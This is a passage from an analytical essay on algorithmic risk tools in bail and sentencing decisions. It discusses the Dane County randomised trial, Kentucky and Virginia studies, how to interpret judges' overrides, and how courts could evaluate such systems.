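A better objective raises g, but this has little effect on outcomes if f is close to zero. Ranking by risk would cut the invented court's rearrests from 119 to 80 without more detentions if judges always followed it. If they followed the system in only a random fifth of the cases where they disagreed with it, rearrests would fall only to about 111.

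Judges may refuse advice because they have other goals, know something that isn't in the file, or distrust the tool. They may also follow advice mainly when they have no strong view. PBS Wisconsin describes a bail hearing in Dane County, Wisconsin, for a man who had missed a court date and had three pending cases, one over an alleged attack on his fiancée. The prosecution wanted a $300 deposit and the defence wanted release on a signature. Asmus, who presided, called it "a close call" and followed the score, which favoured release. If judges mostly follow advice in close cases, it will seldom correct a judge who is confident but wrong.

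In their review, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi distinguish between whether a tool predicts the outcome, whether it predicts better than judges do, and whether judges decide better with it. They point out that a tool can pass any one of these tests and fail the next. The simulated gains in New York concern a model that no judge had seen, so they don't show whether judges would decide better with it.

Most evidence on the last question is weak. In one laboratory study, participants changed their predictions in only 7 per cent of cases after seeing an algorithm's prediction. In another, people with advice forecast better than people without it, but still worse than the algorithm alone. A pooled analysis of 22 observational studies found that after courts adopted risk tools, the odds of incarceration were 0.63 times the earlier odds. A court that had jailed half of its defendants would then jail 39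 per cent, a larger reduction than the "small" one Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe. But more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias.

Mecklenburg County, North Carolina, shows why such studies are hard to interpret. The county replaced an older tool with the Public Safety Assessment in 2014. MDRC's *Evaluation of Pretrial Justice System Reforms That Use the Public Safety Assessment* found that the county then released more defendants with no increase in missed court dates or new charges. The county also changed related policies, so the assessment may explain only part of this result.

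### The randomised trial in Dane County

Dane County ran what Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe as the first randomised field trial of AI risk assessment in judicial decisions. For two and a half years, judges saw the PSA for a randomly chosen half of eligible defendants, along with a recommendation of either cash bail or a signature bond, which releases the defendant on a promise to return. A local formula derived the recommendation from the PSA scores and other information. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) analyses interim data on 1,891 cases. The table compares decisions in the two halves, using the formula's recommendation whether or not the judge saw it.

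| | Judge did not see the advice | Judge saw the advice |
|---|---|---|
| Cases | 943 | 948 |
| Decision matched the advice | 69.9% | 75.5% |
| Advice was cash bail, judge chose signature bond | 20.7% | 17.1% |
| Advice was signature bond, judge chose cash bail | 9.4% | 7.4% |
| Judge set cash bail | 25.2% | 25.6% |

Judges agreed with advice they had not seen in 70 per cent of cases, so a high rate of agreement is weak evidence of a tool's influence. Showing them the advice raised agreement by 5.6 percentage points, to about 75 per cent, which reduced disagreements by a little under a fifth. The share of defendants who got cash bail hardly changed. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi give 70 per cent as the rate at which judges followed the advice, but that is the rate among judges who did not see it.

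Randomisation also solves much of the problem of selective labels. Suppose 2,000 defendants are randomly split into two groups of 1,000, and judges give signature bonds to 750 in each group. Without advice, 600 of the 750 behave well and 150 don't. With advice, 620 behave well and 130 don't, so there are 20 fewer wrongful releases. No one knows how many of the 250 people given cash bail in each group would have behaved well on a signature bond. But because the groups were formed at random, each should contain about the same total number of defendants who would behave well if given one. Since 20 more of these defendants got signature bonds in the group with advice, about 20 fewer faced unnecessary cash bail. Advice therefore reduced errors by about 40, although the total number of errors in each group remains unknown.

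This calculation is valid only if the advice affects defendants solely through the judge's decision. It would fail if judges told defendants their scores and some defendants behaved differently as a result.

Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant improvement in judges' accuracy when they had the advice, but the interim data can't exclude a moderate effect. If a quarter of the people with signature bonds failed, the margin of error for the difference in error rates is, by a rough calculation, about seven percentage points either way. Since the advice changed so few decisions, the trial is also a better test of whether these judges respond to the PSA than of what would happen if they followed it.

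The researchers could estimate a range for how well the recommendations would have performed without a judge. For missed court dates and new violent crimes, the recommendations made more errors than the judges, mainly by advising cash bail for people who would have behaved well without it. A large language model also did worse than the judges, though newer models might do better.

This result does not necessarily contradict the New York simulations, because the two comparisons measure different things. Kleinberg and colleagues held the number of detentions fixed and compared how well the algorithm and the judges ranked defendants. In Dane County the rates differed, with the formula advising cash bail in about 36 per cent of cases and judges imposing it in about 25 per cent. The simple error rate also counts an unnecessary cash bail and a wrongful release as equally bad, which implies that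 cash bail is justified only when the risk exceeds a threshold of 50 per cent. For 100 people with a 30 per cent risk, cash bail for everyone produces 70 errors and signature bonds for everyone produce 30. If the court's threshold were 20 per cent, cash bail would still be the right advice for all of them.

The PSA's scores may therefore be useful even though the county's rule for turning them into advice was too harsh by this measure. In their first analysis of the trial, *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020), Kosuke Imai and colleagues had already found that the recommendations might be too severe unless a jurisdiction put enough weight on avoiding missed court dates and new crimes.

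Imai and colleagues also found signs that the PSA affected decisions about women and men differently, which the average effect doesn't show. The PSA seemed to make judges more lenient towards women regardless of their risk, and stricter towards men it rated as risky. This widened an existing gap between the sexes, although the PSA doesn't use gender as an input. The study found no substantial change in racial differences.

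### Kentucky and Virginia

Kentucky's legislature pushed judges to take risk scores seriously in 2011 by making risk assessment a mandatory part of the bail decision. Stevenson examined the results in *Assessing Risk Assessment in Action* (2018), using more than a million criminal cases. Bail practice changed markedly at first, but the release rate rose only a little, and the changes faded as judges returned to their old habits. Missed court dates and pretrial crime also increased. The study compares periods before and after the law, so it supports weaker conclusions than a randomised trial, but it covers a whole state over several years and could therefore detect the fading, which a six-month pilot might have missed.

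Virginia introduced a score in 2003 to help judges divert low-risk people convicted of non-violent felonies from prison. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (2024), by Stevenson and the economist Jennifer Doleac, found that the score led judges to give longer sentences to people with high scores and shorter ones to people with low scores. But it found no robust evidence that reoffending fell. Judges also seemed to rely on the scores less as time passed, as happened in Kentucky. Lawyers often worry about the opposite problem, automation bias, which is the tendency to trust a machine too much.

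Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened in Virginia if judges had always followed the advice to divert. Sentences would have been shorter, fewer people would have gone to prison, and reoffending would have been slightly higher. That result is tentative because it relies on imputation for the people who went to prison. If it is right, always following the advice would have served the legislature's aim of imprisoning fewer low-risk people, but not its aim of reducing crime.

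### What an override means

An imitation objective counts each override, a judge's decision to depart from the advice, as a prediction error, so retraining moves the system towards what judges did. If a tool advises release for 100 defendants with identical files and judges detain 60 of them, a retrained system that follows the majority would advise detention for all 100. The override rate would fall from 60 to 40 per cent even if no decision changed. A vendor could report this fall as better acceptance by users.

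A system meant to pursue social outcomes can end up imitating judges in the same way. If a court's contract rewards the vendor for a low override rate, the easiest way to earn the reward is to predict what the judge would decide. Agreement with judges is therefore a poor measure of success for any tool meant to improve decisions.

The detention tool of US Immigration and Customs Enforcement shows how an agency can remove disagreement by limiting what a tool can recommend. Officers have used the tool, called the Risk Classification Assessment, since 2013 when deciding whether to hold or release immigrants. In 2018 an agency spokesman told Reuters that the agency had removed the recommendation to release in 2017, though officers could still override the tool. His account doesn't establish that officers' earlier overrides prompted the change. By that account, the tool could no longer advise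 release, however low a person's risk. Such a tool would agree almost perfectly with officers who detained nearly everyone, but it would be useless for preventing unnecessary detention.

When a system's objective is a social outcome, a judge can override its advice by mistake, because she has private information, or because she is pursuing a goal that the system leaves out. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) measured how often bail judges' overrides help in a large mid-Atlantic city that had adopted a pretrial algorithm. For each judge, they estimated how many released defendants would have missed court or been rearrested if the algorithm had chosen the same number of people to release. A judge who overrides only because she prefers to release more people would match the algorithm in this comparison.

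In a simple example, the algorithm and a judge each release 80 of 100 defendants, but the judge releases ten the algorithm would have jailed and jails ten it would have released. If three of the ten she released fail and only one of the ten she jailed would have failed, her choices produce two more failures than the algorithm's. No one can observe how jailed defendants would have behaved if released, so the researchers estimated this from the outcomes of defendants released by more lenient judges.

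On average, overrides raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 per cent. About 90 per cent of judges did worse than the algorithm, and the other 10 per cent did better. Nearly 70 per cent of judges made overrides no better than random ones. The results were similar when the researchers counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, which makes it less likely that judges cared about a different kind of misconduct.

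The two groups of judges overrode the tool about equally often and for people with similar files, so the difference in their accuracy seems to come from how they used facts outside the file. The less accurate judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating circumstances. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which police had arrested another released defendant for a serious violent crime. In a survey, they attached more importance to race, while the skilled judges attached more to mental health, drug use and financial resources. Skilled judges were also much less likely to have worked in law enforcement, but this contrast calls for caution because they make up a tenth of the 62 judges studied, or about six people.

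Some of the judges who did badly on this measure might have accepted more misconduct for the sake of racial fairness. In an earlier version of the paper, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2022) found the reverse. The less accurate judges widened the gap in release rates between white and non-white defendants who would have behaved the same way, and the skilled judges generally narrowed it.

The researchers also trained a model to copy each group's decisions. The less accurate judges did worse than their model, as research on judgmental bootstrapping would suggest. The skilled judges did better than theirs, because a model trained on the case file can't reproduce what they learned elsewhere. Retraining a tool to agree with all judges' overrides would therefore add many judges' errors and lose most of what makes the skilled judges' overrides valuable.

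### Leniency towards young defendants in Virginia

Young people reoffend more than older people, so the Virginia tool gave them higher scores, but judges tended to sentence them more leniently than the tool's advice implied. Stevenson and Doleac connect this leniency to a long tradition of giving young people milder sentences because they are less to blame. The Supreme Court relied partly on the same idea in *Roper v. Simmons* (2005), when it barred the death penalty for crimes committed before the age of 18. If prediction were the only purpose of a sentence, the judges' leniency would be a serious and systematic mistake.

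Private information is an unlikely explanation, since it would have to favour young people as a group. Some judges may be making a mistake because they don't know how strongly youth predicts reoffending. Judges may also think prison does more lasting harm to a 20-year-old than to an older offender, which would be a concern about side effects rather than blame. Sentencing records alone can't separate these explanations, but a judge's own forecast of reoffending would help.

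| Judge's forecast | What happens in similar cases | Likely meaning of the override |
|---|---|---|
| Differs from the tool's | The tool's forecasts are closer | Mistake |
| Differs from the tool's | The judge's forecasts are closer | Private information |
| Matches the tool's | Either | A different goal or threshold |

A judge who writes "60 per cent" beside a young man's name, agrees with the tool, and still gives him probation isn't making a prediction error. If the law lets her treat youth as a mitigating factor, the tool's objective is incomplete. The designer could then lower the ceiling on punishment for young defendants, or tell judges that the score doesn't account for blame. Either change would reduce the benefit of prediction, because age is one of the tool's strongest predictors.

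A system trained to imitate judges would automatically learn their leniency toward young defendants, along with other patterns in their rulings. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi report that Virginia judges also departed from the advice according to marital status, employment and race, with Black defendants receiving longer sentences. Training on these rulings would not separate leniency for youth, which the law may permit, from harshness for race, which it forbids. Someone has to examine the reasons for each pattern and decide whether it belongs in the objective.

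### A procedure for reviewers

A reviewer can begin by asking the court or agency to publish the objective. The statement should name the predicted event, the record used to measure it, the time horizon, the threshold and how it weighs false alarms against missed cases, and the goals left to the judge. Michigan officials, for example, have made a claim about a new prison system that outsiders can't assess. Cartwright (2026), in *Michigan Could Use AI To Predict Prisoner Behavior*, reports that the state planned to start testing the system, which assigns prisoners to security levels, on 1 December 2026. Officials expect it to predict violence about 30 per cent more accurately, but they don't explain the figure in their announcement. It could mean that the AUC rises from 0.65 to about 0.70, or that the system identifies 39 of every 100 future attackers instead of 30.

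Next, the system should run silently, producing advice that no judge sees. Half of the cases in the Dane County trial, in which judges received no advice, served as such a test. In those cases, the formula recommended cash bail far more often than judges imposed it. A county that learned this before launch could have reconsidered its rule. A silent run doesn't harm defendants, but it can't show how judges will react to the advice.

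To measure the effect of the advice, the court needs to introduce it at random. It can randomise by case, as Dane County did. But a judge who sees the advice in half of her cases may learn its pattern and apply it to the rest, which would hide part of the effect. Randomising by courtroom or by judge reduces this problem but requires more cases.

A trial needs far more cases if judges often overrule the advice. By the standard formula, it needs a little over 900 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall from 119 to 80 rearrests per 1,000 defendants. Dane County had about that many in each group. If judges follow the advice in only a fifth of the cases where they disagree with it, and rearrests fall only to 111, the trial needs about 25,000 in each group. Few counties could run such a trial alone, so several would have to pool their cases.

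Random introduction also lets the researchers measure effects that the objective omits. They can compare guilty pleas, jobs, children's living arrangements and later arrests between the two groups without predicting any of them for individuals. They should name these outcomes in advance, because comparing dozens of outcomes will produce a few striking differences by chance.

Judges should record a forecast before they see the advice, and give a short reason if they depart from it. Asking for reasons only after an override makes agreement the easier choice, so the court should also ask for them in a random sample of cases where the judge agreed. The reasons will sometimes be rationalisations, so the reviewer should check them against later outcomes. When an override sends someone to jail, there is no outcome to check, and the reviewer has to rely on the comparison with more lenient judges.

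Before the trial begins, officials should write down what would make them expand, revise or withdraw the system. The invented court might expand it if rearrests fell by at least 5 per 1,000 with no rise in detentions, revise the objective if judges gave the same lawful reason for a third of their overrides, and withdraw the advice if detentions rose and rearrests didn't fall. These numbers are value judgments, but setting them early stops officials from choosing whatever standard the system meets. *End of randomization on PSA used during pre-trial initial appearance* (Clark-Bernhardt, 2019) announced that Dane County would start providing the score for all eligible defendants in custody from 3 January 2020. *Randomized Control Trial Evaluation of the Implementation of the PSA-DMF* (Griffin, Danser and colleagues, 2024) summarised the trial's final report four years later. By then, acting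 on a finding against the score would have meant undoing an established practice.

Ben-Michael and colleagues show how to use trial data to find the types of case in which seeing the advice improves decisions, so that judges can be shown it only in those cases. They also derive a cautious rule under which a judge should simply follow the advice only if it is better even under the least favourable assumption about the unobserved outcomes.

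### The Council on Criminal Justice's guidance

The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), a set of steps for agencies considering AI, already includes much of this procedure. Agencies that follow it decide before adoption what data they will track, how large an improvement would justify the cost, and when they will check the results. They also run a pilot with success criteria fixed beforehand, formally decide whether to continue, and record every override with the operator's rationale. Under the framework, tools that influence bail, sentencing or parole also need validation by experts independent of the vendor and the agency, a comparison with approaches that don't use AI, and a way for people to challenge decisions.

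Under the framework's instructions, agencies should compare a pilot with existing practice, but they need not use random assignment. Without random assignment, an agency could easily repeat the Mecklenburg problem and credit a tool with the effects of other reforms. The agency also has to decide what counts as an improvement before it can answer the framework's central question for evaluating a pilot, "Did the AI improve on current practice?" If the objective is to imitate judges, current practice is the standard, and the system can at most make decisions more consistent.

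In September 2026, the Council on Criminal Justice followed the framework with *Critical Case Studies* (2026), which gives three worked examples: police software that drafts incident reports, public defenders' use of general-purpose AI, and tools that assign prisoners to security levels. All three use hypothetical agencies to show how officials might reason through the framework, so they aren't evidence that the procedure leads to better decisions. None concerns a judge who receives advice about bail or a sentence.

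The prison example comes closest, and Michigan's pilot is a real counterpart to it. Prisoners at higher security levels are supervised more closely and often have less access to job training and education. Closer supervision can prevent an assault the system predicted, so a low rate of violence at those levels wouldn't show that the prisoners were misclassified. Missing out on training could also lead to more offending after release, long after the pilot has ended. Michigan is starting with selected men's prisons, and it could learn much more about both effects if it chose at random which prisons adopt the system next.
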